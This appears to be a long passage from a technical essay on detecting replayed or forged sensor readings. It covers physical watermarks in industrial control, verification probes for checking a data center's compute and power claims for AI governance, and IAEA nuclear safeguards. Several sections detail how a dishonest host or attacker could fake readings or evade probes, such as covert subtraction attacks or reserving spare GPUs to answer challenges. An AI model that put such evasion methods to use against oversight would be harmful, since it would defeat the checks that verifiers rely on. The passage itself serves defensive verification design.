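In a simple example with invented numbers, there is one sensor, B and C are 1, 𝒜 is 0.5, the watermark's variance is 1 and the residuals' variance is 4. Then 𝒰 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and a replay adds 2 × 1.33 ÷ 4, or 0.67, to g at each step. Over 100 steps, this raises the average of g from 100 to about 167. In normal operation, g would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so an alarm could easily distinguish a replay from normal operation.

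The watermark makes control less precise. Engineers often score a controller by a cost J, which combines squared deviations from the target with squared commands. The watermark raises this cost by

trace[(U + BᵀSB)Q]

where U is the weight on the commands and S reflects how much a disturbance now will cost later. Both this penalty and the shift in g are proportional to Q, so doubling the watermark's variance doubles both.

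Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore looked for the countermeasures with the best chance of detection for the performance lost. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) still states the design problem this way, with a fixed limit on the loss. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, proved that the best watermark usually puts all the randomness into one combination of inputs. In a plant with a pump and a valve, for example, the watermark would move both in a fixed proportion, and only the size and direction of the joint movement would be random.

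Reading the sensors more often can make replayed readings harder to detect. In Yaghooti and colleagues' model, shorter intervals make each reading noisier, and if the test uses a fixed number of readings, the shift in g shrinks toward zero. Very long intervals worsen control and also weaken detection, so the best interval lies in between. The researchers illustrated this with a simulated quadrotor drone hovering.

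### A 1 kW secret in a noisy load

A simpler test works without a Kalman filter. Suppose a machine's power readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 kW, independently from one second to the next. Every second the controller flips a coin and raises or lowers the load by 1 kW, recording the choice as a sign s of +1 or −1. Nobody could pick this out on a graph. But the controller can multiply each reading's deviation from the average by that second's sign, then average the products:

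c = (1/N) × Σ sₖ(yₖ − average)

If the readings are live, each deviation is sₖ plus noise. Since sₖ × sₖ is always 1, the products average 1. If the readings are a recording, they are unrelated to today's coin flips, so the products average 0. In both cases the standard error of c is about 5/√N. After 625 readings, or 10 minutes and 25 seconds at one reading per second, the standard error is 0.2, so the two averages are five standard errors apart. With the alarm level halfway between them, at 0.5, the chances of a false alarm and of a missed replay are each about 0.6%.

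A stronger signal shortens the test but disturbs the machine more:

| Secret variation | Readings needed | Time | Variance added to the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 kW | 2,500 | 42 minutes | 0.25 kW² |
| ±1 kW | 625 | 10 minutes | 1 kW² |
| ±2 kW | 157 | Under 3 minutes | 4 kW² |
| ±5 kW | 25 | 25 seconds | 25 kW² |

The coin flips must be independent, but the load's own fluctuations need not be, because random signs cancel slow fluctuations as well as fast ones. Slow equipment is more of a problem because it lengthens the test. If the machine took ten seconds to respond, the controller would have to hold each sign for at least that long, and the test could take up to an hour and three quarters.

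Weerakkody and colleagues use the same principle for more complex equipment. They run a model that responds only to the watermark and multiply its output by the reported readings. The product averages above zero for live readings and zero for false ones made without knowledge of the watermark. This test can also help distinguish an attack from a fault. A worn valve may set off the chi-squared alarm, but the watermark should still show up in the readings.

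They also propose a watermark in which the controller randomly withholds some of its commands. In their simulations, combining withheld commands with added noise sometimes detected attacks better than noise alone. A watermark that changes slowly can also improve detection, but its next value is easier to guess.

### Dynamic watermarking

The chi-squared test looks only at the size of the residuals, so an attacker who can produce false residuals of the right size will pass it. Dynamic watermarking adds a check on their relationship with the secret. Over a long run, it requires that

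average of rrᵀ = P
average of r × earlier watermark = 0

The second average is zero for live readings because the prediction already accounts for the watermark. In the 1 kW example, if the prediction included the secret sign, a live residual would contain only noise. A replayed residual would contain the negative of the current sign, so the average would be −1.

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, give the resulting guarantee for linear systems. If both conditions hold in the limit, the average square of what the attacker adds to the readings must be zero. This covers attackers who know how the equipment behaves, but only if they alter the readings and not the inputs. The guarantee requires an unlimited number of readings, whereas a working detector uses a sliding window, so it can miss brief attacks and sometimes raises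 false alarms.

Attackers may control the sensors themselves. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense*, consider a system in which some sensors report false measurements. Even correctly signed measurements would have to show the right response to the watermark.

Early versions of the test assumed that the equipment always responded in the same way, which poorly describes a car that brakes and turns. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) rescaled the residuals at each moment so that the test would work while the car's behavior changed.

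The test can also fail because the model is incomplete, even if the attacker does nothing clever. In simulations of a self-driving car, *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) found that the test couldn't show whether an attack was under way when the model left out the wind affecting the car. Including the wind in the model solved the problem.

### Tests on vehicles, robots and a water system

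Porter, Joshi and colleagues compared dynamic watermarking with three older detectors, the chi-squared test and two tests with memory, on a Segway robot that followed a set path. They believed this was the first real-world evaluation of any of the four. Dynamic watermarking detected attacks that the other three missed, and the robot followed its path as closely as before.

In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) then replayed recorded measurements to a one-tenth-scale rover and to a detailed computer model of a car. Both vehicles changed speed and turned during the tests. The researchers repeated the tests several times and report detecting the replays quickly and consistently.

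The most detailed results from a process plant come from Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*. They used a scaled-down city water network in Singapore with real pumps, valves and tanks. In an earlier experiment there, attackers diverted water and hid the loss by replaying the pressure, flow and valve readings, and a running-total test of the residuals did not detect the attack. To create the watermark, the researchers set the inlet valves of six consumer tanks to random openings between 25% and 45%. They then checked whether the residuals had the distribution expected with the watermark on.

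The share of replays detected depended on the tank and on the number of readings in each test. Tests with 250 readings detected every replay in tanks 2, 4 and 5.

| Readings per test | Tank 1 | Tank 3 | Tank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 67% | 53% |
| 60 | 90% | 72% | 57% |
| 120 | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

All six tanks had the same range of valve openings, although Ahmed and colleagues say that each should ideally have its own. The shared range may partly explain the weak result at tank 6. Their table of results doesn't list false alarms, so the detection rates are hard to compare with those of other methods.

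The experiment also shows that a watermark sometimes has to be conspicuous. Small valve movements didn't register on the flow meters, and openings below 20% or above 45% made little difference to the flow. The researchers had to move the valves a long way and wait for the flow to settle each time, while still meeting consumers' demand on average. Frequent movements also use energy and wear out parts. A valve that can only be open or shut can't carry this kind of signal.

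The recordings in these tests came from normal operation without a watermark. An attacker who began recording after the watermark was added would capture readings that already contained one, a case Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work. A test that only checks for extra variation could miss such a recording, but the coin-flip test would detect it because the old signs don't match the new ones.

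A road test in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) shows that an outside sensor can pick up a secret signal from a real vehicle, although the test was not designed to detect replayed readings. The researchers added secret random variations to a self-driving car's brake values while a car with a human driver followed about 2 meters behind. By comparing the variations with radar speed measurements, they correctly identified which car was self-driving.

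Recent work has also returned to faked video, the example Sinopoli used in his talk. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) tests a robot that works near a person and steers using camera images with depth information. In each of 30 runs, the controller started receiving images from another run while the robot kept moving. With a watermark in the robot's movements, the detector correctly flagged 29 of the 30 replays, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds. Without a watermark, it flagged none.

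Two other recent studies address how to design the signal. *DynaMark* uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the watermark for machine tools. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) designs watermarks for equipment that a linear model describes poorly. In its simulations, the optimized settings improved detection at every noise level tested.

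### Faster detection with less disturbance

A test that always waits for 625 readings may be slow to react to an attack that begins halfway through. Sequential tests update their verdict with every reading instead. In the version by Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, the defender calculates how likely the latest residual and watermark would be during a replay, and how likely they would be in normal operation. The logarithm of the ratio goes into a running total like the one in the chemical reactor tests, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches log F, where F is the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms. The delay before detection is then roughly

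log F ÷ D

where D is the average amount that a replay adds to the total at each step.

In the 1 kW example, D is about 1² ÷ (2 × 5²), or 0.02. If the operator accepts one false alarm a day, F is 86,400 seconds and the delay is about nine and a half minutes. Accepting only one a year adds about five minutes, making the delay a little over 14 minutes. A stronger watermark would raise D and shorten both delays.

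Because attacks are rare, a constant watermark disturbs healthy equipment most of the time. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose switching it on only when there is some reason to suspect an attack. The defender keeps an estimate of the probability that an attack is under way, turns on the watermark when that estimate passes a threshold, and raises the alarm when it passes a higher one. They tested this policy in simulation.

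A good replay gives no reason for suspicion while the watermark is off, but the policy can still start a check because its calculation assumes a small chance that an attack begins at each step. This makes the estimated probability of an attack rise even when the readings look normal. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 per second, for example, the estimate would climb from zero to 1% in about 17 minutes. A live response to the watermark would then bring it down again. Occasional checks rely on the attacker not being able to tell when they are happening. An attacker who could tell might replay readings only between checks.

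### When the attacker can follow the signal

Physical watermarking depends on keeping the random input secret. Weerakkody and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't read the commands. In the 1 kW example, an attacker who could read each sign as the controller sent it could add the current ±1 kW to an old recording. The average product would then be 1, as it is for live readings.

For most equipment, the attacker would also need a model of how it behaves, because commands take time to act and may affect several readings. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (2016) examines Mo and Sinopoli's method, including the later version in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015). The 2016 paper concludes that the detector catches attackers who only eavesdrop and replay, but not those who use what they overhear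 to work out how the equipment behaves.

The Harvey prototype had both the commands and a model, so it could have simulated the response to a watermark that passed through its PLC. Stuxnet's valve attack had only a recording, so a random signal to the valves would probably have exposed it, as long as the check ran on a computer the worm hadn't infected.

An attacker who controls the inputs as well as the readings doesn't even need to know the secret. In a linear system, the effects of different inputs simply add up:

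true readings = response to the defender's commands + response to the attacker's commands + noise

In a covert attack, the attacker calculates the second term and subtracts it from the live readings. The result is exactly what the sensors would have shown without an attack, including the correct response to the watermark. If the attacker adds 20 kW to the machine in the example and subtracts 20 kW from every reading, the average product is still 1. A replay fails the test because it discards the live readings, which contain the response to the watermark.

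Covert attacks require complete information about the system and more resources than other attacks, according to Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi (2019) in *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their detection signal depends on the residuals, the gaps between actual and estimated readings, which grow during a replay until they set off the alarm. They acknowledge that an attacker with the exact model and access to the inputs, readings and state estimate could cancel this signal too, and they assume that the controller itself is secure. These are major obstacles for an intruder but not for the system's owner, so a signal that could expose an owner's replay would have to come from another source and be unpredictable to the owner.

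Defenders also need a good model of the equipment. Liu, Yan and colleagues show how to learn one while the equipment runs and improve the watermark along the way. Their proof assumes that no attack occurs during the learning, so their method has the same weakness as other detectors trained on past readings.

### Changing the equipment or marking the readings

Defenders have several replies to an attacker who has learned the model. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* designs a watermark for the case in which the attacker knows the system but can see only some of the live inputs and readings. Other replies put the model out of date or protect the readings at the sensor:

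| Defense | Why false readings stand out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark designed for partial eavesdropping | The attacker can't calculate the full response | Some live signals stay secret |
| Switching between spare sensors | The attacker doesn't know which readings will count | The attacker controls only a few sensors |
| Changing how the equipment responds | The attacker subtracts the wrong amount | The equipment allows it, and the attacker learns of each change too late |
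| Attaching an extra system with changing behavior | Its readings no longer fit the attacker's model | The plant has secure knowledge of its own state |
| Marking readings at the sensor | A recording carries an old mark | Readings are true when they receive the mark |

A moving target defense changes the equipment's behavior over time. For example, an extra 20 kW of heat warms cooling water by about 2.0 K at a flow of 2.4 kilograms per second, but by 2.4 K at 2.0 kilograms per second. An attacker who always subtracts 2.0 K from the temperature reading will leave 0.4 K unexplained when the pump slows to the lower flow. The defense fails if the attacker can read the pump's speed.

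Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues say that changing the equipment's behavior can expose every kind of attack they consider. This includes zero-dynamics attacks, which affect the equipment without showing up in the readings and which dynamic watermarking can't detect. But many machines can't change their behavior this way. The alternative is to attach an extra system, which relies on trustworthy local sensors that may not be available.

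Marking the sensor readings does not disturb the equipment. *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2021) describes a method that passes each sensor's output through a secret filter before it enters the network. In a much simpler version, the sensor multiplies each reading by a secret number that changes over time, and the receiver divides by the same number. If the number was 0.8 when an attacker recorded a reading of 100 kW, the recording contains 80. If the number is 1.3 when the attacker replays the recording, the receiver decodes it as 61.5 kW. Live readings decode correctly, so the controller works as well as before.

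This makes sensor marks less demanding to run than a physical watermark, but they protect less. Naha and colleagues note that they may fail if the attacker takes over the sensor and feeds in false data before the mark is added. A physical watermark also covers that part of the path, because its signal passes through the equipment and the sensor before anyone can check it.

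## Can a verifier test whether a data center's readings are live?

Physical watermarks suit an owner who wants true readings. If the verifier suspects the owner, it can try a challenge-response probe, an unpredictable request or disturbance whose physical effect must appear in the readings. Researchers have tested such probes on individual sensors and GPUs, but using them to check a whole data center is still a proposal.

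### PyCRA and the race against a forger

An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what comes back. Radar works this way, and so do the magnetic encoders that measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. A nearby attacker can deceive such a sensor by sending a false signal to its receiver, even if all the software is secure.

PyCRA, which Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced in 2015, switches off the sensor's own signal at random moments. The receiver should then pick up only background noise, so any remaining signal must come from someone else. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting too, but only after a short delay, during which the receiver may catch the false signal. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) reports that the method accurately detected attacks on a magnetic encoder and eavesdropping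 on radio tags. The method could also keep the encoder working during an attack.

In *Sampling Race* (2016), Shin, Son and colleagues showed that an attacker can bypass PyCRA completely. They added PyCRA to a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an intravenous drip, and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components.

Their attack works because the receiver samples at intervals and measures nothing in between. According to a summary of *Sampling Race* from the researchers' university, the attacker could react in 2.8 microseconds. At PyCRA's original rate of 200,000 samples a second, the samples are 5 microseconds apart. If the sensor goes silent just after one sample, the false signal has been off for 2.2 microseconds when the next sample comes. The receiver would need more than 357,000 samples a second to catch this attacker, and an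 attacker with better equipment might react faster. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defense for active sensors existed at the time.

A forger in a data center has far more time than the drop-counter attacker, because NVIDIA's built-in power readings refresh only about every 100 milliseconds, roughly 36,000 times that attacker's delay. A program that knew about a probe could easily calculate a false response before the next reading was due. A verifier therefore has to keep the host from learning of the probe in advance, measure the effect independently, or ask for something the host can't produce without doing the work.

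### Three kinds of probe

| | Load change | Set computation | Memory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pause or slow chosen machines | Solve a new problem by a deadline | Compute a hash from data already stored on the GPU |
| Who triggers it | The host on request, or the verifier with its own switch | The verifier, usually through the host's software | The verifier, usually through the host's software |
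| Effect on power | Changes within about a second | Should match a known profile | Very small |
| Effect on heat | Follows over minutes | Follows if the computation lasts long enough | Very small |
| Effect on traffic | Falls, possibly across a whole training run | A short question and answer, while other work may slow | A short question and answer |
| Time scale | Seconds to minutes | Under a second to minutes | A delay of over 350 milliseconds reveals moved data |
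| Disruption | Can stall other machines | Uses computing time and electricity | Takes up much of the GPU's memory |
| Evidence | Design argument | Response times on single GPUs | Response times on single GPUs |

**Load changes.** Suppose the verifier tells the host, without warning, to cut a water-cooled rack's power from 100 to 60 kW. At a steady flow of 2.4 kilograms per second, the temperature rise of the water eventually falls from 10 K to 6 K. It doesn't fall at once, because the metal and water in the rack store heat. In a simple model,

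C × dD/dt = P − G × D

Here D is the temperature rise, P the power, C the heat capacity of the rack and its water, and G the heat that the flow carries away per kelvin, about 10 kW. After the cut, the solution is

D(t) = 6 + 4e^(−t/τ), where τ = C/G

If the heat capacity C is 600 kilojoules per kelvin, the time constant τ is 60 seconds, and the temperature rise is 8.4 K after half a minute, 7.5 K after one minute and 6.2 K after three. If a host reported 6 K immediately, the verifier could tell that the reading was false. Convincing false readings would also have to account for the pumps, since halving the flow doubles τ.

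These numbers are illustrative, and a real rack would need a more detailed model because its parts cool at different speeds. But the host can learn the right curve from its own records of past load changes and could then reproduce the delay, so checking for the delay would expose only a careless forgery.

If all the chips in a training run exchange gradients after each step, pausing a few machines soon makes the rest wait. A 10-second pause that stalls 10,000 chips wastes about 28 chip-hours. Ten such pauses a day would take up about 0.12% of the cluster's time, which may be acceptable. The waiting is also useful evidence, because power use and network traffic should also drop on machines that the verifier never mentioned.

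Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested problems that a remote challenger could send to a GPU. Each problem contains new random values, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The challenger checks both the answer and how long the GPU took.

Some of their problems use matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Multiplying two matrices A and B of the size they used, with 32,768 rows and columns, takes about 70 trillion operations. The challenger can check the result C far more cheaply by choosing a random vector r and testing whether

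A(Br) = Cr

If each entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, a wrong result passes at most half the time, ignoring rounding errors. Five rounds, the number used in the experiments, reduce that to at most 1 in 32 and take about 1/2,000 as many operations as the multiplication.

Other problems require the GPU to guess until it finds an answer that works. The standard deviation of the time this takes is as large as the average, so a challenger would need about 400 answers to estimate the average to within 5%. The time is much more predictable for a problem with many steps, each of which depends on the previous result.

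Answers took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. A slow answer can therefore be a sign of other work. But Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often the method would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they left the choice of time limits to future research. Sending problems continuously also used extra power and slowed the language models.

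They judged the GPUs by response time and measured power only as overhead. To check power readings, a verifier would also need to know how much power each problem should draw. Running the same problem on a trusted chip would help, since Kimpson and colleagues found that their energy measurements agreed to within 2–3% across several A100s of one model. But they estimate that changing a chip's clock speed and voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. A tight deadline would limit how far the host could slow the chip during a probe, but not afterward.

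**Memory checks.** Monfared and colleagues also filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data that can't be compressed. At unpredictable times, the GPU received a new random value and had to compute a hash from that value and the stored data. If someone had moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for other work, the GPU had to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly

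ΔT ≈ S/B

where S is the amount of data fetched and B is the speed of the connection. In 550 tests, responses using data in the GPU's own memory and responses using data from main memory differed by more than 350 milliseconds. The delay was also visible when a model with 72 billion parameters took up so much memory that it pushed some of the test data out.

In the overhead tests, the check used little extra power and hardly slowed the models. But it would leave only 20 GB of memory free on an 80 GB GPU, so it suits chips that the host declares idle better than chips running large models. It provides almost no evidence about power or temperature readings, because it barely affects either.

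Monfared and colleagues chose each waiting time between checks uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds and saw no practical advantage in other distributions. But a cheat could start 30 seconds of hidden work just after a check, and the chance of another check during that work would be only 25%. With exponentially distributed waiting times averaging the same 60 seconds, the chance would be 39% whenever the cheat began. The uniform schedule does guarantee a check at least every two minutes.

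### Can a fast answer prove which machine replied?

*SAGE* (2022) describes a program that makes a GPU calculate a checksum of the program's own code. Altering the code should either make the checksum wrong or slow the calculation measurably. The program that times the calculation runs in a protected area of the server's main processor. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken such protected areas, so a verifier who distrusts the host has reason to distrust the timing too.

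A verifier could measure the time from outside, but network delays would make the result less precise. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, says that software-based checks of this kind require the device to be within one network hop. They also assume that the device has no outside help, nobody can write a faster version of the code, and the work can't be split among processors. A host with thousands of GPUs and expert programmers could make all three assumptions false. The memory check tolerates more network delay because its timing gap is large.

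Helpers are a particular problem because data centers have many identical chips. Monfared and colleagues suggest using small rounding differences to identify which model of GPU answered, but the differences don't show which individual chip did. If a verifier sends problems to 500 of 10,000 chips at a time, a host could set aside 500 chips to answer every problem while the other 9,500 do undeclared work. The verifier could prevent this by testing all 10,000 at once, but that would take much more computing time.

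Memory checks would make this trick harder if each chip had different random data. The data for 10,000 chips would total 600 terabytes, but 500 spare chips with 80 GB each can hold only 40 terabytes. The spare chips would have to fetch most of the data after each request, and the verifier could notice the delay. The verifier would have to keep the method of generating the data secret so that the host couldn't recreate it.

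### When the request passes through the host

A host that receives the instruction "pause rack 14 for 30 seconds" can leave the rack running, calculate how power, temperature and traffic would have fallen, and report those values. The Harvey prototype answered operators' commands in the same way. Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, because the host still receives the instruction before it has to report the readings.

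The host has fewer options if the verifier triggers the probe directly or owns a sensor:

| How the probe starts | Who owns the sensors | What a dishonest host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A request to the host | Host | Calculate all the readings and change nothing |
| A request to the host | Verifier owns the rack's power meter | Change the real power, then calculate matching temperature and traffic readings |
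| The verifier's own switch | Host | Subtract a fixed amount from live readings |
| The verifier's own switch | Verifier owns the rack's power meter | Do hidden work that uses no more power than the declared work |

In the third arrangement, for example, the verifier could connect a 5 kW heater to the rack's supply and switch it on at secret times. The correlation test used for watermarks could then expose a recording. If the host multiplied every reading by 0.8, the heater would appear to draw only 4 kW. But, as with a watermark, subtracting 20 kW from every reading would leave the heater's pattern intact.

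A power meter owned by the verifier would reveal the missing 20 kW. The host would also have to carry out any load change the verifier requested. The meter must measure the chosen machines and no others, because otherwise the host could pause different machines on the same cable. Temperature and traffic readings from the host would still need separate checks, since the host could calculate false values that fit the true power.

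Kimpson used known training runs to check the detectors in the current-probe experiment. One faulty detector had missed every hidden training episode and raised no alarms on declared work. It flagged only 0.17% of the known training, so the check exposed it immediately. The check didn't expose the detector corrupted by training in its reference recording, because that detector still flagged more than 99% of the known training.

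The memory check could also bypass the host's software. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that existing chips could use it.

### Mains frequency as a timestamp

The electricity grid already supplies a signal that changes unpredictably. Mains power alternates at about 60 hertz in the United States and 50 in Europe, but the exact frequency drifts as supply and demand change. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) gives the American range as plus or minus 0.02 hertz. Audio recordings can pick up these changes in the hum of electrical equipment, and video can pick them up in the slight flicker of lights.

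The pattern is nearly the same throughout a connected grid at any given moment, as *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (2020) explains. In North America, a network of recorders stores it with exact times. To date a recording, an analyst extracts its frequencies r₁, r₂ and so on, then looks for the starting time s that minimizes

Σ (rₖ − fₛ₊ₖ)²

where f is the stored grid frequency. A long recording usually gives a more distinctive match than a short one.

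A verifier could apply the same method to the electrical waveform from a data center's power meter, comparing its frequency with the grid frequency measured at the same time at another outlet on the same grid. A waveform recorded last week would carry last week's frequency. The comparison wouldn't disturb any machines, but the meter would have to supply detailed waveform data, because a power figure reported once a second doesn't contain the frequency. Forensic work on recordings supports using grid frequency to date them, but using it to check a dishonest data center is a proposal.

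A host on the same grid can measure the frequency just as easily as the verifier can. It could then generate a false current waveform

i(t) = √2 × I × sin(θ(t))

where θ(t) follows the live mains and I is whatever current the host wants to report. The frequency would be right and the amount of current false. The frequency is useful against a simple replay because nobody could have known it in advance, but it isn't secret from anyone connected to the grid. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either, because a data center running on its own generators has a different frequency from the grid's.

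## How can a verifier keep its own sensors honest inside the host's building?

The verifier's own power meter would expose many of these forgeries, but it would sit in the host's building, on the host's cable, and probably run on the host's electricity. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked under similar conditions for years, using unattended instruments in plants whose owners they have to treat as possible cheats.

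### Equipment shared with a plant's operator

Enrichment plants already have scales and gauges, so the IAEA must choose between sharing the operator's instruments and installing its own. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the IAEA, lists the arguments on each side. Sharing saves money, reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation and can provide data the agency could not otherwise get. But an operator who can reach the equipment, or who knows exactly how it performs, may be able to defeat it more easily.

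The agency assumes a state is helping the operator. Tolk and Zendel describe this adversary as knowing everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy to practice on, and it can make an exact replacement for any enclosure it damages.

The agency seals shared equipment after checking it. The operator may then approach it only with an inspector present, according to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008). Agency staff maintain the parts that matter for security, and the agency must approve every software change.

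The operator may also have to declare its own figures before it sees the agency's data. Otherwise, if the agency's meter at a 10-megawatt data center read 1% low, an operator that saw the reading could leave 100 kW of computing out of its declaration, and the two figures would still agree.

Tolk and colleagues recommend signing data as close to the sensor as possible. Anyone who reaches a cable carrying unsigned data can replace the signal, so the sensor, that cable and the electronics all need tamper-indicating enclosures, which make it obvious if someone has opened them. Signed readings can travel over unprotected cables, and in at least one installation they cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

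The designers of one safeguards system put long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitized their signals, and the builders laid them without protective conduit. Fixing the mistake took several hundred meters of conduit and a series of sealed junction boxes. Inspectors have to check the surfaces of such conduit and boxes regularly, sometimes from scaffolding. Placing the electronics nearer the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

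People often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's equipment or data. Tolk and Zendel write that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

### Weighing uranium at Georges Besse II

Uranium hexafluoride arrives at an enrichment plant in steel cylinders and leaves in other cylinders as enriched product or depleted tails. While a cylinder is connected to the plant, it rests on load cells, which convert its weight into an electrical signal. Garner and Whitaker's *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data from UF6 Cylinder Feed and Withdrawal Stations* describes a typical station in which four load cells feed a junction box. A weighing indicator turns the combined signal into a number and passes it to the operator's PLC.

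Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021), in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data*, explain how inspectors use these weights at Georges Besse II, a large French plant run by the company Orano. They receive a weight from each station every 10 minutes, along with data from the plant's more precise accountancy scales and from mass spectrometers, which measure enrichment. Their software checks two balances:

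feed = product + tails
feed × enrichment = (product × enrichment) + (tails × enrichment)

Garner and Whitaker's model plant turns 9,258 tonnes of feed at 0.711% uranium-235 into 1,552 tonnes of product at 3% and 7,706 tonnes of tails at 0.25%, and these figures satisfy both equations. If an operator connected an undeclared feed cylinder, the cylinder's falling weight would upset the balance. The new approach has cut the IAEA's inspection days at the plant by 60%.

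The weights all reach the inspectors through Orano's PLCs, so anyone who controls the PLCs could falsify them together. An operator who understated feed, product and tails by 10% each would leave both equations balanced, as in false data injection. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, object to load-cell monitoring in general because the agency doesn't fully control the load cells, so their readings aren't fully independent evidence.

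In 2008 the project's planners considered splitting the raw signal from the load cells but judged it unrealistic. Inspectors instead rely on unannounced visits to confirm that the data collected in their absence were genuine. During these visits, they take gas samples and check which feed stations hold cylinders. An operator hiding a tenth of the flow would have to hide the cylinders as well. France already has nuclear weapons, so it has less reason than most states to cheat at a civilian plant. Inspectors might not accept the same arrangement elsewhere.

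Sandia has developed a device that could get sensor data to inspectors without going through the PLC. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the device copies the operator's data stream as near the sensor as possible, then authenticates and encrypts the copy for the inspectors. Sandia reports a field test at Springfields in Britain. Someone could still falsify the data by tampering with the load cell, the sensor that measures weight.

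Orano's data arrive only every 10 minutes because more frequent readings might reveal commercial secrets or details of the centrifuges. Garner and Whitaker simulated how much accuracy a plant would lose with longer intervals. If readings are infrequent, inspectors may miss the moment when a cylinder is completely full or empty and use a weight taken while it was still filling or emptying.

| Time between readings | Error in the plant's yearly uranium-235 balance |
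|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,563 kg |
| 12 hours | 562 kg |
| 6 hours | 185 kg |
| 4 hours | 83 kg |
| 3 hours | 37 kg |
| 2 hours | 8 kg |
| 1 hour | 0 kg |

The IAEA treats 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so readings would have to come at least every three hours. That interval assumes the connecting hoses don't affect the weight. If they add 7 kg, the error with four-hour readings rises to 310 kg. Garner and Whitaker suggest taking an extra reading whenever a station's door opens or closes.

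A power meter can avoid this problem by keeping a running total of energy, as a household electricity meter does. The total includes all the energy the site used between readings, although it doesn't show when the site used it.

### The on-line enrichment monitor

The IAEA has more control over its on-line enrichment monitor, which it first installed in January 2016 at Natanz, the plant that Stuxnet had attacked. A nuclear agreement limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment. According to the IAEA, checking that limit by shipping samples to Austria could take three weeks or longer, while the monitor works around the clock.

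A detector beside the pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas is present in total. In simplified form,

enrichment = constant × gamma-ray count × temperature ÷ pressure

In *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) explain that the monitor needs no radioactive source and can sit outside the halls that contain the centrifuges. Sealed boxes hold its components, special tubing connects them, and a special paint shows any attempt to tamper. The monitor can run on batteries, and its computer encrypts the results before sending them.

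The pressure reading needs as much protection as the gamma-ray detector. If the gas were enriched to 4% and the pressure gauge read 10% too high, the calculated enrichment would be 3.64%, just within Iran's limit. *Monte Carlo Uncertainty Quantification for an Unattended Enrichment Monitor* covers both a device that shares the signal from the operator's gauge and a separate sensor for the inspectors. Goldston and colleagues describe the second arrangement, in which the pressure sensors are inside the IAEA's sealed enclosure.

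*Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* describes an earlier instrument at a plant owned by the enrichment company URENCO. The instrument was normally accurate to within 1%, but its readings sometimes jumped. Such jumps matter because a false alarm could lead to an accusation against a government. Goldston and colleagues say that unattended instruments must have extraordinarily low false alarm rates.

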